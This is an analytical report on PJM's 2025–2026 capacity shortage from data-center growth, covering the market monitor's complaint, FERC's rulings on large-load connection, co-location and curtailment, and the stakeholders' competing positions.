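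The utility would also have to explain the wait to a customer it has a legal duty to serve. Utilities would have to carry out any curtailment, but one commenter told PJM that some do not have a control room that operates around the clock.

Utilities were divided. East Kentucky wrote in August that states and PJM should keep large-load connections "commensurate with new supply additions", which is close to the monitor's position. It differed from the monitor on whether the supply had to be new, arguing that a utility that has already built more plants than it needs should not have to pay for capacity again when a data center arrives.

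**Owners of existing plants** benefit from the shortage. At the latest auction price, a plant with 1,000 MW of accredited capacity earns about $119 million a year, roughly 11 times as much as at the 2024/25 price. The monitor's queue would tend to lower that income by keeping new data centers out of the auction until they had supply. It would also take away customers, because developers required to bring new generation could not meet that requirement by contracting with an old nuclear plant.

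A company with many plants can gain by leaving one out of the auction, because doing so can raise the price paid to all the others. The Office of People's Counsel's *PJM’s fixes to broken capacity market fall short* repeats the Maryland advocate's estimate that Talen may have gained more than $300 million this way in the July 2024 auction. The estimate does not show that Talen left plants out for that purpose.

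Plant owners defend high prices by saying they keep plants open. When consumer advocates challenged the result of that auction, Constellation replied that owners had already reversed decisions to close more than 1 GW of plants, Utility Dive reported. That benefit was small compared with the increase of more than $12 billion in the auction's cost.

**Companies that build power plants** want a price they can count on for many years. Competitive Power Ventures, which develops gas plants, asked PJM in November 2025 to guarantee new plants the auction price for ten years. It called the assumption that enough data centers would bring their own generation "unrealistic". This is a serious objection to the monitor's plan, which depends on developers and power companies making deals for new generation. The company also warned that the next two auctions might both fall well short of PJM's requirement,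 and both did.

It expected that a plant entering PJM's next regular round of applications, which closed in April 2026, could not start construction until about April 2028. A gas plant that then took 44 months to build would open at the end of 2031. A data center that had to wait for it would be delayed more than five years, unless the plant qualified for a faster track.

Wind and solar developers objected to that faster track. Apex Clean Energy called it "queue-jumping" at the expense of projects that had waited for years. MAREC Action, a trade group, said the minimum of 250 MW of accredited capacity would exclude nearly all renewable projects because of their low accreditation.

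**Data center developers** care most about speed. They preferred almost any alternative to the monitor's queue, which was the only main option under which a finished data center might get no grid power at all.

### Data centers beside power plants

The companies allied against the complaint disagreed about "co-location", in which a data center sits beside a power plant and takes electricity directly from it. Plant owners like it because they can sell to a rich customer at a negotiated price, and developers like it because they may get connected faster. Utilities are wary of it because the data center may pay less toward the grid, or nothing.

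In November 2024, FERC rejected an agreement that would have let Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania send more power to an Amazon data center next door. Exelon and American Electric Power, which own large utilities in PJM, had opposed it. Constellation then filed a complaint arguing that the rules were in "limbo" and that Exelon's utilities were blocking similar projects, according to Utility Dive.

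The monitor agreed with the utilities' proposal that co-located data centers pay their share of the cost of the grid. It wrote that the plant owners' approach would "impose costs on other market participants", Utility Dive reported. In the complaint, the monitor also objected that some owners wanted to take plants out of the market to serve data centers. If a plant with 100 MW of accredited capacity leaves the market, the region is 100 MW shorter, just as if demand had grown by that amount, and the data center gets its reliable supply by taking it from other customers.

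On 21 November 2025, Constellation asked FERC to speed up its rules for co-location. Utilities owned by Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL urged FERC to ignore the request, warning of "a recipe for market uncertainty". FirstEnergy and Constellation then both protested the monitor's complaint.

The dispute continued after FERC ordered PJM to create new services for co-located data centers. The Data Center Coalition complained in 2026 that PJM's version of one service, which does not guarantee delivery, was too restrictive to be very useful. The monitor thought it was too generous because large customers could use it to avoid paying for the transmission system, Utility Dive reported.

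### Company conduct in 2026

While FERC and PJM worked on the rules, companies kept looking for power, including from existing plants. The investment firm Hull Street Energy agreed to buy the 677 MW Lee County station in Illinois and the 590 MW Tait station near Dayton, Ohio, from Rockland Capital. Both plants run mainly when demand peaks. Together they have 1,267 MW before accreditation, equivalent to nearly a fifth of PJM's latest shortfall. The monitor urged FERC to reject the sale because the new owner might divert the plants to data centers, according to Developments Today's *A power plant sale is turning into a broader fight*. However, the change of owner would not by itself take the plants off the market.

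Amazon and PECO, Exelon's utility in the Philadelphia area, made a transmission security agreement for a planned data center in Falls Township, Pennsylvania. FERC approved the agreement, RTO Insider reported. Such agreements require the customer to make a financial commitment before the utility invests. They protect other customers if the data center never opens, but they do not add generation.

Homer City Generation, which was planning a power plant and a data center in western Pennsylvania, told PJM in November 2025 why it was hard to build the two together. PJM wanted to reserve its faster track for plants whose customer already had a contract for electric service. But utilities would not take a new plant into account in their studies until it had its own connection agreement. Neither project could go first, and a utility that studied the data center alone could call for power lines that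 the plant would have made unnecessary. Homer City asked for a joint study, with both projects withdrawing if either one failed.

As an alternative, East Kentucky urged that utilities build the plants themselves where state law allows it. In many PJM states, utilities gave up their plants when the states opened generation to competition. Owning plants again would let them earn a regulated profit on generation as well as wires. Independent producers would lose business, and customers would again bear the risk that a plant turned out to be unnecessary. The monitor warned in its October memo that failing to deal with data centers could "create the conditions for a return to cost of service regulation".

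Utilities and data center companies backed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which data centers are to pay the full cost of the resources they need. In comments to PJM dated 30 June 2026, the Data Center Coalition (2026) wrote that its members were "fully committed to bearing the costs associated with serving their load".

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued that PJM's plan for a backstop procurement of about 7,000 MW did not honor the pledge, because PJM would charge the cost to whole areas, where other customers might end up paying it. The objection is more to PJM's billing than to the companies, since even a data center willing to pay might not be billed.

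It is also not entirely clear which costs the companies mean. In the small region from earlier sections, a new data center paid $14,100 a day for its own capacity, while the higher price cost everyone else another $46,800. A company that pays only the first amount can truthfully say it has covered the capacity it uses. The monitor also expects it to prevent the second amount by bringing new supply so that the price does not rise. The monitor wrote in its October memo that paying for a substation or making "a large financial commitment to purchase power" was not enough.

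In 2026 the monitor proposed that new data centers sign 15-year contracts for new generation or rely on its backstop auction, BTW Media reported. That would make the pledge mandatory, and the industry has tended to resist mandates. On 20 February 2026 the Data Center Coalition (2026) asked Maryland legislators to vote against the current draft of a bill on how large customers connect to the grid and when they cut their demand.

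## What federal regulators decided in 2026

FERC denied the market monitor's complaint on 23 March 2026 without deciding whether PJM may make a data center wait. It wrote that it was dealing with the same problems in other cases. By mid-October it had approved a faster track for new power plants and ordered PJM to justify or change its rules for large customers. It had also rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail data centers. That left PJM with no approved rule of its own for delaying a new data center when capacity is short, or for cutting it off before other customers.

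### The March denial

FERC found that the monitor had proved neither that PJM's tariff was unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory nor that PJM was violating its tariff, a statute or a regulation. The decision was unanimous, as NYSRC reported.

The monitor believed that PJM already had the power to make data centers wait. According to RTO Insider, FERC found that the monitor had not shown that, without that power, PJM would be breaking any law or regulation or that its governing documents would be unjust and unreasonable.

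FERC's reading of the reliability standards most weakened the monitor's case, which starts from PJM's duty to provide reliable service. FERC wrote that NERC's standards require PJM to determine how much capacity the region needs and identify any shortfall, but not to fix one. On that reading, PJM did what the standards require when it announced in December 2025 that it was more than 6,600 MW short. The much larger shortage that appeared after the monitor filed its complaint did not help the monitor's case, because PJM had reported it.

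This is probably the right reading of the standards, but it has the odd result that PJM calculates a target nobody has a firm duty to meet. Utilities and retail suppliers are responsible for a share of the region's capacity, but most meet that obligation by paying for whatever PJM's auction buys. If the auction falls short of the target, the region still lacks the plants it needs, even though the suppliers have paid and PJM has reported the gap.

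FERC also faulted the form of the complaint. In a passage that NYSRC quotes, FERC wrote that its rules set "certain basic requirements not satisfied here". PJM's main objection in December was similar. PJM argued that the monitor had described an authority PJM was not using and had not identified a violation.

FERC wrote in its order that the decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues the deficient complaint raises", and that the monitor and others had raised "very important issues" about reliable transmission service and resource adequacy. An agency can easily write this without acting on it, but FERC did open its own case on PJM's rules for large customers within three months.

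### What FERC left undecided

FERC found that the monitor had not proved PJM's rules unlawful. It did not decide whether those rules allow PJM to refuse a data center, although a reader of the headlines might have concluded that they do not. Similarly, a court that rejects a tenant's suit because nothing obliges the landlord to evict a noisy neighbor has not decided whether the landlord could do so. In a summary for its members, PJM (2026) likewise reported only that the monitor had failed to meet its burden of proof.

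PJM could therefore still propose a queue under section 205, and FERC would have to judge that proposal on its merits. FERC also did not decide whether to adopt the monitor's definition of reliable service, which requires enough capacity as well as enough transmission, and it did not offer a different one.

The monitor might have done better to base its complaint on its fallback position, that PJM needs explicit rules. That argument could still have failed, but the monitor would at least have identified a flaw in the tariff. In June FERC itself objected that PJM's tariff lacked certain provisions, although the ones it named concerned transmission.

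FERC wrote in March that it was already "considering and adjudicating" the complaint's issues in other proceedings. RTO Insider reports that the commission expected further filings from PJM on data centers beside power plants, a backstop procurement, and connect and manage. It was reasonable to wait for those filings, since PJM's board had chosen its policy only two months earlier.

The monitor had argued in the complaint that PJM had no authority to order the curtailments it was considering. A clear answer from FERC in March might have led PJM to design its connect and manage plan differently. Instead, PJM worked on the plan until August, and FERC rejected most of it in October, partly because it intruded on the states' authority.

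### A faster track for new plants

In its first major ruling after the denial, on 9 June, FERC accepted PJM's "expedited interconnection track", which lets a few large power plants skip the usual line for PJM's studies. PJM had filed the proposal on 27 February and amended it on 10 April. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026), FERC reasoned that the region would soon need more capacity and that the track would help a limited number of projects add a lot of it quickly.

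The track accepts up to ten requests per calendar year, for new plants or expansions. FERC (2026) also referred to an earlier fast track, the Reliability Resource Initiative, which it had ruled on in 2025. The main difference is that developers can apply to the new track every year.

Ten plants at the minimum size of 250 MW would add 2,500 MW, just over a third of the shortfall in the latest auction. Ten large gas plants could add several times as much. But the limit applies to requests, and PJM cannot make the applicants build.

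The timetable also rules out many gas plants. A developer who applied on 31 July 2026, when the process took effect, would get PJM's results around the end of May 2027. That would leave about 26 months to get the plant running, while a new gas plant takes 44. The track is therefore much better suited to developers who have already ordered turbines or can expand an existing plant than to those starting from nothing.

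A plant that took the full three years PJM allows would open in July 2029, just after the two years for which PJM is already short. The ruling was sensible for the longer term, but data centers that open in 2027 or 2028 will mostly have to share existing plants.

### The orders of 18 June

In October 2025, the Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. FERC agreed in April 2026 that there was "an urgent need for thoughtful reforms", and on 18 June it issued separate orders to six grid operators. Sorg and Paullin reported that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that if the operators failed to fix the problems, FERC would dictate the solutions. *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that he called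 this "a statement of duty" and not a threat.

In the order for PJM, FERC found that the tariff "appears to be unjust, unreasonable, or unduly discriminatory or preferential". It gave PJM and its transmission-owning utilities 60 days either to "show cause" why the tariff was lawful as it stood, or to explain what changes would fix it. The order covers four subjects:

1. How a utility or other customer applies for transmission service for a large load, how PJM studies the request, and what operating requirements apply afterwards.
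2. What the necessary grid upgrades cost, and a standard agreement to recover that cost from the customer that needs them.
3. New transmission services for "flexible" large loads, which are willing and able to limit their use of the grid at certain times.
4. The terms for power plants that serve a large load beside them or close by.

FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It left out loads beside power plants because it was handling those in another case.

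The cost agreement is meant to protect other customers if a project fails. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and a substation for a data center that never opens. Without an agreement, the utility may recover the money from all its transmission customers over several decades. The agreement makes the customer that asked for the upgrades pay instead. FERC also wanted PJM to credit such payments against the amount the utility may collect from everyone else, so that the utility could not recover the same $100 million twice.

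The fourth subject addresses problems like the one Homer City Generation had described to PJM, in which a power plant and its data center could not get through their separate studies. FERC gave the example of a load no more than two substations away from the plant. If a 500 MW data center and a 500 MW plant are that close, separate studies might show a need for one new line to bring power to the data center and another to carry it away from the plant. A joint study might show that the region needs neither, because most of the power would flow from the plant to the data center.

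The four subjects do not include a shortage of power plants. FERC wrote that it was "concerned with PJM's need to ensure adequate generation to serve new large loads", but on this issue it required only a report within 30 days explaining what PJM intended to do. It did not require PJM to defend a tariff that lets large loads connect without any check on the region's capacity.

The likely reason is that the Federal Power Act leaves authority over power plants to the states. In a July presentation, PJM (2026) also described the order as an exercise of FERC's authority over transmission that respected the roles of others. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because FERC approves the capacity market's rules and could have asked PJM in June to justify its treatment of large loads there too.

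PJM submitted its answer on generation, the *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026), on 20 July. The report was an update on proposals still under discussion. PJM had announced the latest shortfall six days earlier, but its board settled the revised curtailment plan a week after the report, so FERC's deadline fell just before the decisions FERC most needed to know about.

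The June order is hard to reconcile with the March denial. Both arose under section 206, which puts the burden of proof on whoever brings the case, including FERC. In March, FERC was not persuaded that the lack of clear rules for large loads made PJM's tariff unlawful. Three months later, it found that the tariff appeared unlawful because it lacked such rules, and noted that PJM had not yet proposed any.

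The cases differ in that the June finding is preliminary and FERC based it on comments from many parties in a national proceeding, while the monitor had filed 13 pages. In those comments, Exelon reported that data center demand in its Chicago-area territory had grown by 27% a year, and two groups that promote better use of power lines said that PJM might host as much as 70% of future US data center development. Still, the monitor had written in November that more explicit rules were "plainly needed", and FERC has now agreed with regard to transmission.

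FERC had already ordered PJM in December 2025 to write rules for data centers beside power plants, and these cases have progressed further. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) says customers must take one of three kinds of transmission service. These are ordinary service, with a temporary version that does not guarantee delivery until the necessary upgrades are finished, a fixed amount of grid power with guaranteed delivery, or a fixed amount without that guarantee. In April, FERC required PJM to correct its definition of these data centers and remove them from its provisions on customers' own generators, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026). On 18 June, FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*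 (2026) ruled on objections to the December order and required more revisions. PJM interpreted the ruling to mean that customers on the new services should also pay certain administrative charges and some of the cost of running plants out of their usual order to relieve crowded lines. None of the services resolves a region's capacity shortage, because they determine how a data center uses the transmission system.

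### The backstop procurement

PJM had planned to accept offers for new capacity from 30 September to 21 October. At the end of September FERC approved only part of the plan, mainly because of concerns about how PJM would allocate the cost, and PJM postponed the purchase. Howland reported that FERC's chair called the situation a "mess". Marcellus Drilling News wrote that FERC had frozen the procurement. That was the effect, although FERC had not rejected buying extra capacity, because PJM could hardly sign long contracts before it knew who would pay for them.

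The allocation matters because a backstop contract can outlast the data center that prompted it. Suppose PJM buys 500 MW for 15 years, the term the governors had asked for, at the latest auction price of $325 per MW-day. That comes to about $59 million a year, though new plants would probably cost more. If the data center is canceled after two years, someone still owes about $770 million over the remaining 13, and households could end up paying much of it.

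In a filing at FERC in early October, the Energy Department argued that PJM should be able to track continuously whether each project opens or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled". Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, described the filing as rare and said that tracking would help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible. Tracking would make it easier to identify whose project had failed, but PJM or the utility would also need a deposit or a binding contract to recover the money from a developer that had gone bankrupt or left the region.

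PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. Howland reported that the consultancy ICF concluded the plan reduced the risks to utilities. PJM now intends to settle the amount on 28 April 2027, about five months after it had planned to finish choosing the winners. If it signs contracts then, a gas plant that takes 44 months to build will open in late December 2030. The region's generation shortage will last longer if demand grows as PJM once expected.

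The delay may still turn out to be lucky. Utilities cut their demand forecasts that autumn, and the purchase might now be a small fraction of the original target. If FERC had approved everything in September, PJM could have committed customers to paying for thousands of megawatts for data centers that utilities no longer expected.

### The October rejection

PJM submitted its revised version of connect and manage on 13 August, as the "Interim Resource Adequacy Service". PJM (2026) limited the service to new large loads, and only to the part of their demand that they had not matched with new capacity. PJM would calculate the maximum amount each year for the whole region and for each utility's area. PJM left out areas where utilities supply themselves outside the auction.

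For example, a 500 MW data center needs about 470 MW of accredited capacity by PJM's formula. If its supplier had secured 282 MW from a new plant, that would cover 60% of the requirement, and the interim service would apply to the remaining 40% of the data center's demand, or 200 MW. The data center would still normally run at full power. Power Magazine reported that PJM would order cuts only when conditions on the day required them. If the cuts were not enough, PJM would continue with its usual emergency steps.

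On 9 October FERC rejected the interim service, along with the related rules on bringing new capacity. Howland reports two reasons.

The regulators' first objection was that the plan intruded on the states' authority. PJM had let utilities and states choose which customers would face cuts, but that was evidently not enough to avoid the problem. The ruling supports the monitor's argument that PJM lacked the authority to order such cuts.

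FERC's other reason for rejecting the plan was that it appeared discriminatory, as developers had argued more than a year earlier. This reason seems to have been less important, because Marcellus Drilling News attributes the rejection mostly to the states' authority.

FERC kept two small parts of the plan. One lets PJM change how it tracks large electricity users, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026). A good record of which projects are going ahead would help PJM avoid buying capacity for projects that are not.

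The ruling left curtailment largely to the states, according to *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A state can still have its utilities cut off new data centers first, but in states that don't, households could lose power while a nearby data center keeps running.

The October ruling also threatens the monitor's proposals, which PJM's plan had come to resemble. If FERC objects to any rule that makes capacity depend on a new customer's own supply, the monitor's version could fail too. If it objects mainly to PJM controlling how much power retail customers use, a queue might be easier to defend, because PJM would be acting on a utility's request for transmission service. In June, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how PJM studies those requests.

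Even then, the utility would be waiting because the region lacked power plants, and FERC has avoided saying whether that is a valid reason to delay transmission service. A state with a legal obligation to serve the data center would probably object that the wait intruded on its authority at least as much as a few hours of curtailment would. That objection would be reasonable, since a three-year wait would leave the customer without grid power the whole time.

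### The monitor's position after the denial

The monitor still held that data centers should bring new supply, but it put more effort into separating their costs from everyone else's. It proposed that PJM hold a special capacity auction for data centers and take their demand out of the regular one. Only new generation could sell in the special auction, Utility Dive reported.

In the small region from earlier sections, adding a data center to the shared auction raised the other customers' combined bill by $46,800 a day. In a separate auction, the data center would need 94 MW from a new plant. If that capacity cost $400 per MW-day, the data center would pay $37,600 a day instead of the $14,100 it would pay in the shared auction, but the other customers would pay nothing extra.

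This neatly solves the cost problem and discourages doubtful projects, because a developer with no real plans is unlikely to commit to paying for a new plant. It does less for reliability in the next few years, because PJM would still have to decide whether the data center must wait for the new plant to open.

PJM's reply was noncommittal. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Shields, told Utility Dive that PJM was "grateful for the sheer volume of analysis" from the monitor. He said PJM was discussing the issues with stakeholders, which would probably lead to "one or more" proposals to FERC in the following months.

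In its August report, the monitor put the capacity cost of existing and forecast data centers at $10.48 per megawatt-hour for the first seven months of 2026. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 a month toward this cost if its supplier passed on the full amount. According to Utility Dive, the monitor also said the total cost "will continue to grow" until someone deals with the addition of large data centers.

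In November, after FERC's ruling, the monitor returned to the idea of a separate auction. It joined state ratepayer advocates in urging PJM to delay the December capacity auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, Howland reported. This request was more limited than the complaint, because a delay would not have stopped any data center from connecting. PJM would still have needed a way to supply the data centers. But the monitor was right that time was short, because once an auction is over, customers must pay its price for the whole year it covers.

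### PJM's November plan for a joint review

FERC's June order originally gave PJM until 17 August to respond. Grid operators could ask for up to 90 more days if they submitted a detailed plan for their own reforms, according to *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026), a presentation by NASUCA, the national association of state consumer advocates. PJM filed its proposal on Monday 16 November, the first working day after the 90 days ended.

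PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, Howland reported. The review would show PJM where new supply and demand were close enough to share lines. It would also help joint projects like Homer City's.

A joint review would give the monitor something it had asked for, since large customers would have to go through a PJM process alongside power plants. But a data center would wait for PJM to finish a study, whereas under the monitor's queue it would wait until there was enough capacity, however long that took. If the study found enough room on the lines, PJM could connect the data center even if the region were thousands of megawatts short of capacity.

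The filing is unlikely to let PJM withhold a connection because the region lacks generation. The June order required changes only to the rules on transmission and its costs. *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026), which outlined PJM's response in August, listed four requirements that closely matched the subjects of the order. It described the goal as a "robust process" for providing guaranteed and non-guaranteed transmission service. A test of the region's generating capacity would have gone beyond both the order and the outline, and the October ruling gave PJM another reason to leave it out.

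Large customers also objected to the plan. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, wrote on 1 December that a "mega queue" would slow new power plants and customers' connections. He is director of transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy large amounts of electricity, so its members would be among those waiting.

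The concern is reasonable for data centers. A developer can finish a very large data center in 12 to 18 months, so a year of studies could become the slowest part of the project. If PJM started only one review a year, a developer who had just missed the deadline might wait almost two years for an answer. The effect on power plants is less clear. PJM already expects its new process for them to take one to two years, and a gas plant then takes far longer to build.

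Combining the two could also delay power plants because data center projects are more likely to withdraw. Suppose ten projects share the cost of a $200 million upgrade, at $20 million each. If three data centers withdraw, the other seven owe about $29 million each, or PJM has to work out whether they still need the upgrade. Some of the seven may then withdraw too, and PJM has to study the rest again. Large deposits would discourage speculative applications, but even a serious developer might withdraw after losing a tenant halfway through the year.

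Other grid operators filed their proposals on the same day. Some proposals included rules under which large customers bring their own capacity, according to Howland. Even if PJM's filing does not raise the question, FERC will therefore probably have to decide whether a grid operator can require a large customer to bring new supply.
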